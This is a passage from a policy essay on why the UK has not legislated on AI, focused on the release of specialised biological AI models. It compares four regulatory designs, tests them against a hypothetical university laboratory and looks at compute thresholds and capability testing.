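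The government has probably not looked systematically for gaps in AI regulation either. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded Narayan that her committee's predecessor had asked for an analysis of these gaps in 2023. He replied that he had not seen a review covering all of AI. He gave online safety as an example of a gap that ministers had found and acted on, and said he couldn't speak for regulators outside his department.

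Looking for harms and then acting works reasonably well for online safety, where harm is frequent and visible and a regulator can order a platform to change. It works badly for pandemic risk, because the first clear evidence that a biological model had enabled an attack might be the outbreak itself. If the model's weights were public, no regulator could then recall it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the campaign group Liberty, objected to Narayan that AI, unlike medicines, had no real system of prior approval in Britain. He answered that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet" and that AISI's early testing made up for the lack of prior approval. That testing covers few, if any, specialised biological models.

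### Access that depends on goodwill

Narayan has often cited AISI's early access to models as evidence that the voluntary approach works. When Onwurah asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, he said its access was "unparalleled globally" and he had seen no reason to change its design. In August he called the access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had anything similar. Ministers haven't said outright that a law would make companies less cooperative, but if they believe the access is valuable and depends on goodwill, they have a reason not to upset the companies.

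This argument was much weaker by the end of September than it had been in February. Within weeks of Narayan's August interview, the interruption of AISI's testing had shown that its access was not secure. By his own test, this looked like a change in the "mechanism" that should have led him to consider regulation, but he negotiated instead, with some success.

His choice was defensible, because a British law might not have prevented the interruption. But he can no longer argue that AISI's access is secure and that its legal status therefore needs no attention. He can still argue, more modestly, that compulsion could make a fragile relationship worse.

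The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, including the large American companies, and those companies still want to sell in the EU. Britain has a smaller market and therefore less bargaining power, but the EU's experience makes it unlikely that developers would leave over a moderate testing requirement.

### Staying close to Washington

Journalists and critics have inferred that alignment with the US government is one reason for the missing bill, but no minister has publicly said so. In February 2025, The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with Donald Trump's administration. Earlier that month, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, although the British government gave its own reasons, including a lack of practical detail on global governance.

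A year later, Lord Rook, a Labour peer, raised the question with Narayan, citing rumours that Britain was moving away from other countries because it wanted a technology deal with the US. Narayan did not directly confirm or deny the rumours. He called the US "a very key ally" but listed the other governments he had been meeting, including those of South Korea, India and France.

The explanation fits the delays of 2025 well, but it fits late 2026 less well, because by then Burnham was publicly calling for international guardrails that Trump had dismissed as unnecessary. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's emphasis on winning the AI race against China. A prime minister whose main concern was to avoid disagreement with Washington would probably have said less. However, it is politically easier to call for guardrails than to impose legal duties on American companies,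 and Burnham has not yet imposed any. It is hard to judge from outside whether Washington could still block such a law in practice.

### The limited reach of British law

One reason ministers have given is that blocking access to AI systems would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. In September, peers proposed amendments to the cyber bill that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Cabinet Office rejected this "kill switch" on those grounds, telling BBC News that the UK could not "simply turn AI off". Burnham prefers international principles to come before a national law for similar reasons.

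A British ban on publishing a model would offer especially limited protection against biological risks. Developers elsewhere could still release a similar model, and a pathogen made abroad with it could reach Britain within days.

There is a good precedent for Burnham's approach of seeking an international agreement before passing a domestic law. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and Parliament passed the Biological Weapons Act two years later so that Britain could ratify it. But both superpowers supported that treaty from the start. The Manchester Compact would need both an American president who has dismissed guardrails and a Chinese government that is competing with him to agree. If Britain waits for that agreement, it may wait well beyond 2027.

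The limited reach of British law is also a poor reason to do nothing about British developers. Parliament regularly legislates on matters that cross borders, such as money laundering and weapons exports, because it can at least control what people do within the country. Narayan himself made a similar argument in October. He said that if the state could not meaningfully control technologies the country depends on, neither could the people it represents. He was speaking about AI developed abroad, but the state also has no routine control over the release of models developed in British universities.

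### Open science

Ministers have hardly mentioned open science in their public statements on AI legislation, and Narayan did not raise it in February. It appears instead in documents such as the 2023 strategy, which approvingly describes AlphaFold's open release, and UKRI's principles on research data.

For university biologists, the most important reason may be that a law requiring permission to publish a model would change their work far more than OpenAI's. The protest over AlphaFold 3 showed how strongly many scientists object to restrictions.

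Some commentators also see open models as an economic opportunity. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites Tom Ough, who argued in UnHerd that Britain could gain influence by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. General limits on model release would make that strategy harder, but limits on only a few models with dangerous biological capabilities would hinder it much less.

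The government already accepts some limits on openness in biology, including on how much dangerous detail journals publish, so ministers could argue for some limits on releasing models while still supporting open science. They haven't yet explained how they would balance such limits with open science.

### Parliamentary time and political attention

The 2023 white paper said ministers expected to give regulators a duty to consider its five principles "when parliamentary time allows", a standard phrase for a bill without a date. Parliamentary time really is limited, because a government can pass only so many bills in a session, and contested ones take longer. According to Mondaq's September commentary, another King's Speech is not expected before late 2027, so a large AI bill before then is unlikely.

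Still, ministers have found time to legislate on what they consider urgent. Since 2024 they have passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, after a long dispute with the Lords over AI and copyright, and used the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with chatbots. On 30 November they promised a further amendment to the cyber bill that would commit them to reviewing whether its new rules should cover government services. They could have added a short clause on model testing to one of several bills if they had agreed on what it should say.

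The harder part seems to have been agreeing on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, which the government was struggling to do in October, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Burnham also came late to the subject. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he told MPs he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Week, thought AI had been "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July.

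That seems to have changed because of AISI's letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had enabled. Both drew his attention to hacking and self-improving AI. No biological incident has had the same effect, which may help explain why work on biological models has not moved beyond studying options.

### The critics' case and the government's answer

The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued most persistently against waiting. Its director, Gaia Marcus, warned that "wait and see" turns into "whack-a-mole", with ministers dealing with each harm only after it appears. Polo made the same criticism of the October announcements, which she said contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She was right, and Burnham's November statement added no legal duty to test models before release or to withhold dangerous ones.

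The institute also points to public opinion, and Lord Holmes cites its finding that 89% of people polled supported an independent regulator for AI. But people can support a regulator without having a view on what it should forbid. The question was also about AI in general, so ministers can infer little from it about whether the public wants limits on biological models.

Peers and human rights groups have focused on existing regulators. The equality, privacy and online safety regulators are meant to apply existing law to AI. But according to Lord Holmes, representatives of all three told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that technology was moving faster than traditional regulation. The equality regulator's budget had been frozen for more than a decade. Chakrabarti said none of the three had the power to approve or reject a new AI product.

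Narayan answered that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other technology, and that regulators mainly need the expertise to enforce it. The government had set up a fund to help them gain that expertise, and Ofcom, which regulates online safety, had hired many more machine learning engineers. That answer is reasonable for discrimination or privacy, where Parliament has already decided what is unlawful and made a regulator responsible for enforcing it.

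Relying on existing regulators largely fails for biological models, because none of the bodies that enforce the laws on pathogens and exports has a clear duty to consider whether a university should publish a model's weights. Lord Holmes, writing about AI generally, complained that some sectors had no regulator at all, and the release of biological models is a good example. Giving regulators more expertise or a larger budget would not fix this without a new power or duty.

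### Specialised biological models

Ministers have mostly discussed regulation with large general-purpose models in mind. Several of their reasons for not legislating are weaker for specialised biological models, and one is stronger.

| Reason | Large general-purpose models | Specialised biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Britain wants investment from a few large companies | A law would affect British universities and start-ups directly, but many of their models pose little risk |
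| Rules going out of date | Abilities change with each release | New tools appear quickly and from many developers |
| Access through goodwill | AISI needs companies' permission to test before release | Anyone can download an open model, so permission matters much less |
| Relations with Washington | Most of the leading developers are American | Rules for British developers would give the US little reason to object |
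| Limited reach | The main developers are abroad | Many developers are abroad, and copies spread freely |
| Open science | Little effect on models that companies already keep closed | A direct conflict with how academic biologists work |
| Parliamentary time | Compulsory testing would probably need an Act | A full scheme would need an Act, but ministers could try smaller changes by order |

The two reasons that best explain the government's caution towards OpenAI and Anthropic, access and relations with Washington, therefore hardly apply to a university group in Britain. Narayan's comparison with the internet is also less convincing here. A chatbot has so many uses that a regulator would struggle to approve them all in advance. A model trained to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity is more like a medicine or a listed pathogen, because it has a narrow purpose and a hazard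 that experts can describe.

Ministers' voluntary alternative to a law also leaves out most specialised models. Labour aimed its promised bill at companies developing "the most powerful" models, and when the bill didn't appear, AISI's agreements with those companies took its place. Most developers of biological models were outside the bill's scope and aren't covered by the agreements, so they are subject only to funding conditions and laws written for other purposes.

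The July 2026 promise to examine options for legislation on AI-enabled biological capabilities appears to be the first to deal with that gap directly. Burnham's government had not published any options by early December, and his office did not mention the promise in its statement on the four guardrails.

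## What could a law on releasing biological models require, and would it work?

In July 2026 the government promised to look at legislation on AI-enabled biology, but it left almost everything undecided, including which models a law would cover and what their developers would have to do. British researchers have been proposing partial answers since 2024, but their main proposals do not include a law on releasing models.

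### What ministers have promised and what is only reported

The promise is one item on a list of ambitions for the 12 months from July 2026. The UK government said it would "scope options to legislate" as soon as parliamentary time allowed, including to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". (Dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.)

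Ministers could keep this commitment by studying the options and then rejecting all of them. The phrase "AI-enabled biological capabilities" could cover specialised models, chatbots that give laboratory advice, or both. The legislation is also supposed to implement "recommendations in the Biological Security Strategy", but the 2023 strategy contains no recommendations about releasing models, so officials still have to work out what to recommend.

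The word "proportionately" is the best clue to the government's thinking. Jarvis (2025) had already said in *Genomics*, a written answer to Parliament on behalf of the Cabinet Office, that measures to reduce the security risks of engineering biology should "remain proportionate". A law that covered every biological model would be hard to reconcile with that, because most pose little risk.

A second idea has appeared only in a news report. In August 2026, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg story that ministers were considering whether to intervene in how closely AI companies work with academic institutions that hold large genome datasets. The story relied on unnamed sources, who did not identify any company or institution, and the government's on-the-record statement did not mention partnerships.

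The sources also didn't specify whether they meant human or pathogen genomes. Human genomes would be of little help to someone designing a virus. Pathogen sequences would be much more useful, but public databases already hold many of them, so restricting partnerships would help mainly where an institution had data that nobody else could get.

The government had already issued guidance on human data. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out how government-funded data holders should decide who may use their data, including applicants from abroad. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, welcomed the guidance. Its *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) mentions recent concerns about data from UK Biobank, a large health research database, and describes the use of secure data environments, where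 researchers can analyse data without taking a copy away. Ministers plan to review whether to make this guidance law too.

Since August the government has mostly created and funded institutions. Reid sees this as its general approach to AI, which is to set up new bodies outside existing departments to research and monitor the technology. The Cabinet Office wants the AI Biosecurity Lab to build "deep research collaborations" among AI companies and life scientists, so ministers are now encouraging partnerships broadly like those they were reportedly considering restricting. They could still do both, for example by approving only some partners. The government does not appear to have introduced a bill or opened a public consultation on the release of biological models by early December 2026.

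### Four designs

*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (Smith, Rose and colleagues, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2024) recommended that the government regularly assess the risks of biological tools, fund research into safeguards and write guidelines for developers, which would be voluntary at first. Smith and colleagues didn't propose a law because they thought nobody yet understood the risks and remedies well enough to get its scope right. Halstead, in his analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also recommended regular government assessments, and thought compulsory approval before release might eventually become necessary.

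Neither proposal names an enforcer or a penalty. Those in the table are illustrations, mostly borrowed from British rules on comparable hazards.

| Design | Trigger | Duty | Possible enforcer | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess | Training on listed pathogens, or a listed task | Assess the risk, notify the regulator and wait before release | Health and Safety Executive | Fine or up to two years in prison |
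| Managed access | A score above a set level in a capability test | Keep the weights private or share them only with vetted users | AISI, with new legal powers | Large civil fine |
| Licensing | A capability on a short statutory list | Get approval before release | Home Office | Up to two years in prison |
| Funding and computing conditions | A public grant or time on a public supercomputer | Agree a release plan and check it again before publication | UKRI | Loss of funding or computing time |

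#### A duty to assess risk before release

The developer would write a risk assessment describing what the model can do, how someone might misuse it and why the planned form of release is safe enough. It would send this to a regulator and wait, perhaps for 30 days, before publishing the model. Parliament could limit the duty to models that have learned from the sequences of listed pathogens or that perform listed tasks, such as predicting how a virus could escape immunity. The penalties in the table are those for breaking the rules on work with genetically modified organisms, which also require a risk assessment first.

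Halstead, like Smith and colleagues, proposed that the government do this work by searching the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities. This would be easier for scientists, but the government would find many models only after their release, and a developer usually knows more about a model than its paper contains. A duty on developers would therefore go further than either proposal.

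The United States briefly had rules closer to such a law, under an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The order made the developers of some large biological models report their development plans, any efforts to identify dangerous capabilities and their protection against theft. Trump revoked it in 2025. Compulsory checks also have some support in the industry. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party testing of AI models, including for whether they could help with biological weapons, though he was probably thinking more of models like his own company's than of university tools.

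A duty to assess wouldn't by itself let anyone stop a release. A university could complete an honest assessment, find a serious risk and release the model anyway, unless Parliament also gave the regulator power to object during the waiting period.

#### Managed access above a threshold

A law could allow developers to release models above a set level of capability only through managed access, and require them to protect the weights from theft.

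Smith and colleagues suggested restricting some capabilities to some users, as one of several safeguards that researchers should develop and test. *From Turing to Tomorrow* included a similar option for researchers with relevant expertise. Neither set a legal threshold. According to Hindustan Times, RAND also lists access restriction among several layers of defence and warns that no single safeguard is enough.

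The secure data environments for human genomes are a useful British precedent, because researchers there already accept working with data without owning a copy. But the holders of such data are mostly large institutions with staff to manage access. A small university group whose grant has ended can't vet applicants for ten years. The government would probably have to pay for a shared service to host these models, or the rule would in practice stop small groups from releasing them.

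#### Licensing the highest-risk models

A licensing law would require anyone releasing a model with certain capabilities to get a regulator's permission first. The list of capabilities would need to be short, perhaps limited to designing a pathogen that can spread between people. The regulator could refuse, approve an open release or require managed access.

Halstead comes closest to proposing this when he suggests that developers of "especially high-risk tools" might one day have to seek approval. The Home Office already uses this kind of control for animal research, where it licenses the establishment, the project and the person who does the work. Doing a regulated procedure without a licence can lead to two years in prison.

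#### Conditions on public funding and computing

UKRI could make a release plan a condition of each relevant grant and require the university to review it once the model is finished. Ministers could attach the same terms to the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. This probably wouldn't need an Act, because UKRI can already enforce conditions on its grants.

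Smith and colleagues wanted UKRI to fund research into safeguards, but did not propose making safeguards a condition of funding. Neither they nor Halstead proposed conditions on computing. The closest precedent is an American policy from the Trump administration. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, it requires researchers, institutions and federal agencies to identify and manage the highest-risk life sciences research before the government awards any money. The policy is based on the possible consequences of the research instead of a limited list of pathogens, which makes it easier to apply to a computer model.

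### One laboratory under four laws

A hypothetical example shows how much the law's design would matter. Scientists at a British university train a protein model with 300 million parameters on 20 billion amino acids from public databases, then train a second version further on proteins from influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The second version predicts which mutations would stop an antibody from binding to a virus, and the scientists want to use it to design antibody drugs that keep working as the virus changes. In tests it does slightly better than the tools anyone can already download. A UKRI grant paid for the project, the university supplied the computers, and the scientists want to publish the weights of both versions with their paper.

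Under a duty to assess, the scientists could put the general version online immediately if it involved no listed task and no significant training on listed pathogens. The virus version would trigger the duty. They might spend a week comparing it with existing tools, conclude that it adds little risk and publish it a month later.

Under managed access, the laboratory would have to restrict the virus version if officials had set the threshold at the level of the best public tools, because it scored slightly higher than they did. If officials had allowed a margin above those tools, the laboratory could publish it. Restricting this version would achieve little, since anyone could download something almost as good.

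A narrow licensing law wouldn't affect either version, because predicting how a mutation affects one antibody is very different from designing a virus that spreads. The scientists could publish the same day without contacting anyone.

When the laboratory applied for its grant, UKRI might have made it a condition of funding that any version trained on dangerous viruses be shared only with vetted researchers. The scientists would then publish the general version and give vetted researchers the other on request. They would have to follow this plan even if they later concluded that the restricted version posed little risk, unless UKRI agreed to change it.

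| Design | The laboratory as described | The same laboratory with private money | A far more capable virus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess | Publishes the virus version after a month | Same | Assesses and waits, but can still publish unless the regulator has power to object |
| Managed access | Depends on the exact threshold | Same | Must restrict access |
| Licensing | Publishes at once | Same | Needs a licence if the capability is on the list |
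| Funding conditions | Restricts the virus version | Publishes at once | Follows its release plan, but only if it has public money |

None of these results fully controls what other people do with the model afterwards. If the laboratory published only the general version, someone else could add the virus proteins from public databases and repeat the extra training. If the law covered adapted models, a British scientist who released the altered model could face the same duties as the original laboratory. None of the four designs would cover someone who kept the altered model for private use.

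### Small models and computing thresholds

Governments often decide which models to regulate by how much computing was used to train them. The American order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Halstead found at most three publicly known models that seemed to exceed it.

The invented laboratory's model would fall far below the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of units of data. For the general version, this gives 6 × 300 million × 20 billion, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/2,800 of the threshold. A single AI chip doing 150 trillion operations a second would finish the training in under three days.

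Models trained with less computing aren't reliably less dangerous either. Hindustan Times notes that the capability of general AI grows predictably with computing and data, while in biology a fairly small model with good specialised data can design new bacteriophages. Evo 1, one of the models used to design the bacteriophage genomes, has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 1.3 × 10²² operations. That is roughly an eighth of the American threshold, so it would not have triggered a report, even though the model could help write a complete working genome.

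The law could instead apply to models based on their training data and purpose, which developers know and can answer questions about in a few minutes. This rule would still cover some harmless models, such as a drug-discovery tool trained on a few flu proteins, but their developers could just fill in a short form. It could also miss a general model that has learned something dangerous from apparently harmless data, so the regulator would need to be able to ask about models the rule doesn't cover.

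This objection applies least to funding conditions, because UKRI sees a grant application whatever the size of the model. It applies most to conditions on public supercomputers, because a group that needs one chip for three days has no reason to ask for time on Isambard-AI.

### Measuring capability before release

A threshold is useful only if somebody can measure what a model can do. Smith and colleagues didn't think evaluations were yet a practical way to assess biological tools, which can be dangerous to test. Testing can also cost a lot without answering the right question. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which advises AISI's American equivalent, recommends choosing the worst outcomes first, then identifying the capabilities that could lead to them, and then designing tests.

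Some capabilities can be tested more safely. Testers can withhold from the model everything scientists learned about a virus after a certain date, ask it which mutations will spread, and compare its answers with what happened. The EVEscape study ran a similar test on the virus that causes COVID-19, using information from before the pandemic. Such a test needs no new virus and reveals little that isn't already public. But it works only for pathogens with a well-documented history, and a good score on past mutations doesn't prove that a model can design something new.

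Even a fairly accurate test would restrict many harmless models if dangerous ones are rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so fewer than one in six of the restricted models would be dangerous. If officials first used data and purpose to narrow the group to 200 models, including all 20 dangerous ones, the same test would flag 18 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones. A simple assessment of data and purpose should therefore come before a strict threshold.

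A duty to assess is least affected by errors in testing because it requires a reasoned judgement, not an exact score. Managed access is most affected, since a small error can determine whether a laboratory can publish. Its mistakes are easier to correct, though, because a developer can open a restricted model later but can't recall one it has released openly.

### Copies that cross borders

A British law could not stop a laboratory in another country from publishing a similar model. Halstead warned that developers might also move abroad to avoid regulation, which is easier when a model needs only modest computing power. Britain could not rely on other countries to have similar rules either. The American order is no longer in force, and Halstead found that the EU's AI Act did not cover specialised biological tools and would need amending to do so.

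University researchers are probably less likely than companies to move abroad in response to such a law. A professor has students, colleagues and often a laboratory in Britain, and is unlikely to leave because of a one-month wait. A start-up with ten employees and foreign investors could move more easily, but a narrow law would affect very few start-ups.

A stronger reply is that the most dangerous models may be hard to replace. Holding back a model that could do something no other tool can might give governments months or years to improve vaccines and DNA screening. The delay might be short, since MIT researchers matched AlphaFold 3 in about six months, but they were working on a popular problem with obvious medical uses. Holding back the invented laboratory's virus version would make almost no difference, because similar tools are already public.

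The government is also working with other countries. Over the year to July 2026, it presented a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls, and planned to support extra controls on toxins, equipment and technologies. If the group agreed to control a narrow class of models, developers in every member country could face similar rules. But its members decide by consensus, its guidelines are not legally binding, and China is not a member.

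This objection applies least to managed access. Foreign scientists could send requests to a model hosted in Britain, so they would have less reason to build their own version, and nobody would get a copy to pass on. A licensing law could achieve the same if the regulator made managed access a condition of approval. None of the four legal designs would help much against a dangerous model from abroad. DNA screening would then be one of the few remaining controls before someone could make what the model had designed.

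### The cost to defensive research

Vaccine makers are the people most likely to need a model that predicts dangerous mutations. The UK government reported in July 2026 that a University of Cambridge team had developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team intended it to protect against a whole family of viruses, beginning with coronaviruses, even after they mutate. Making such a vaccine involves working out how a virus might change, which an attacker would also want to know. Halstead acknowledged that it is difficult to reduce misuse without interfering somewhat with good uses.

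Delay would be the most serious drawback during an outbreak. If a new strain of bird flu began to spread between people, a 30-day wait for a model that could help choose the vaccine might lead to more deaths. Parliament could allow temporary approval in an emergency, as it does for medicines. The MHRA used that power in December 2020 to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine before it had a full licence. A similar rule for models could let public health laboratories in Britain and abroad have the weights immediately, without making them public.

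Restrictions can also harm science in ordinary times, because other researchers find errors in a model by running it themselves, and they often improve it. Managed access can preserve some of these benefits if reviewers and established groups get the weights quickly. But scientists at poorly funded universities, or in countries that the vetting staff know little about, may wait longer or never get access, and new outbreaks often begin in those places.

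A duty to assess would burden each laboratory least, so this objection applies to it least. Licensing would affect fewer laboratories, but almost all of them would be working on serious diseases, and the burden on each would be much heavier. The duty is light partly because it prevents so little. Only a licensing requirement, a compulsory access rule or a power to object would legally stop a developer determined to publish a dangerous model.

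### Combining the designs

Parliament could combine several designs in a graded system, as the rules on genetically modified organisms already do. Scientists who plan to work with a modified microbe assess the risk and put the project in one of four classes. Once the laboratory has registered its premises, projects in the lowest class mostly need good records, while projects in the top two classes need the Health and Safety Executive's consent before they start.

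A law on models could work in much the same way. Most developers would answer a few questions about data and purpose and hear nothing more. A smaller group would write a full assessment, and the few whose models have a capability on the statutory list would need a licence, which could require managed access. The invented laboratory would probably be in the middle group and publish after a month.

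Enforcement would be harder than in the GMO system, where a safety inspector can walk into a laboratory and look for unregistered freezers. A scientist can upload a small model from home. The regulator would depend on universities to tell their staff about the law, on journals to ask for proof of an assessment, and on websites that host models to remove those that broke the rules. The law would work well for most scientists, because they want to comply, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted to publish a dangerous model anonymously.

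The regulator would also need two kinds of expertise that different bodies now hold. The Health and Safety Executive knows how to inspect university laboratories, while AISI knows how to test AI models but has no published record of testing specialised biological ones. Splitting the work between them could be sensible, provided the law made one of them responsible for the final decision.

Scientists need to know what the law covers, but a detailed list of capabilities could tell an attacker which models to look for. Halstead thought that governments should keep even their assessments of published tools private for this reason. An Act could name broad tasks, such as designing viruses that infect people, and leave the exact tests to confidential guidance for the laboratories concerned. Courts would then have to decide how much a scientist can reasonably be expected to know before facing a criminal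 charge.

Smith and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was too early to define the scope of a law. This is now a weaker objection to a duty to assess, because the RAND Europe index has shown that experts can sort tools by risk from published evidence. It is still a good objection to a law that specifies safeguards, because researchers have not yet shown which ones work on an open biological model. Ministers could first test the assessment form by having UKRI use it for a year on the models it funds, and counting how many projects it delays and how many releases it changes.
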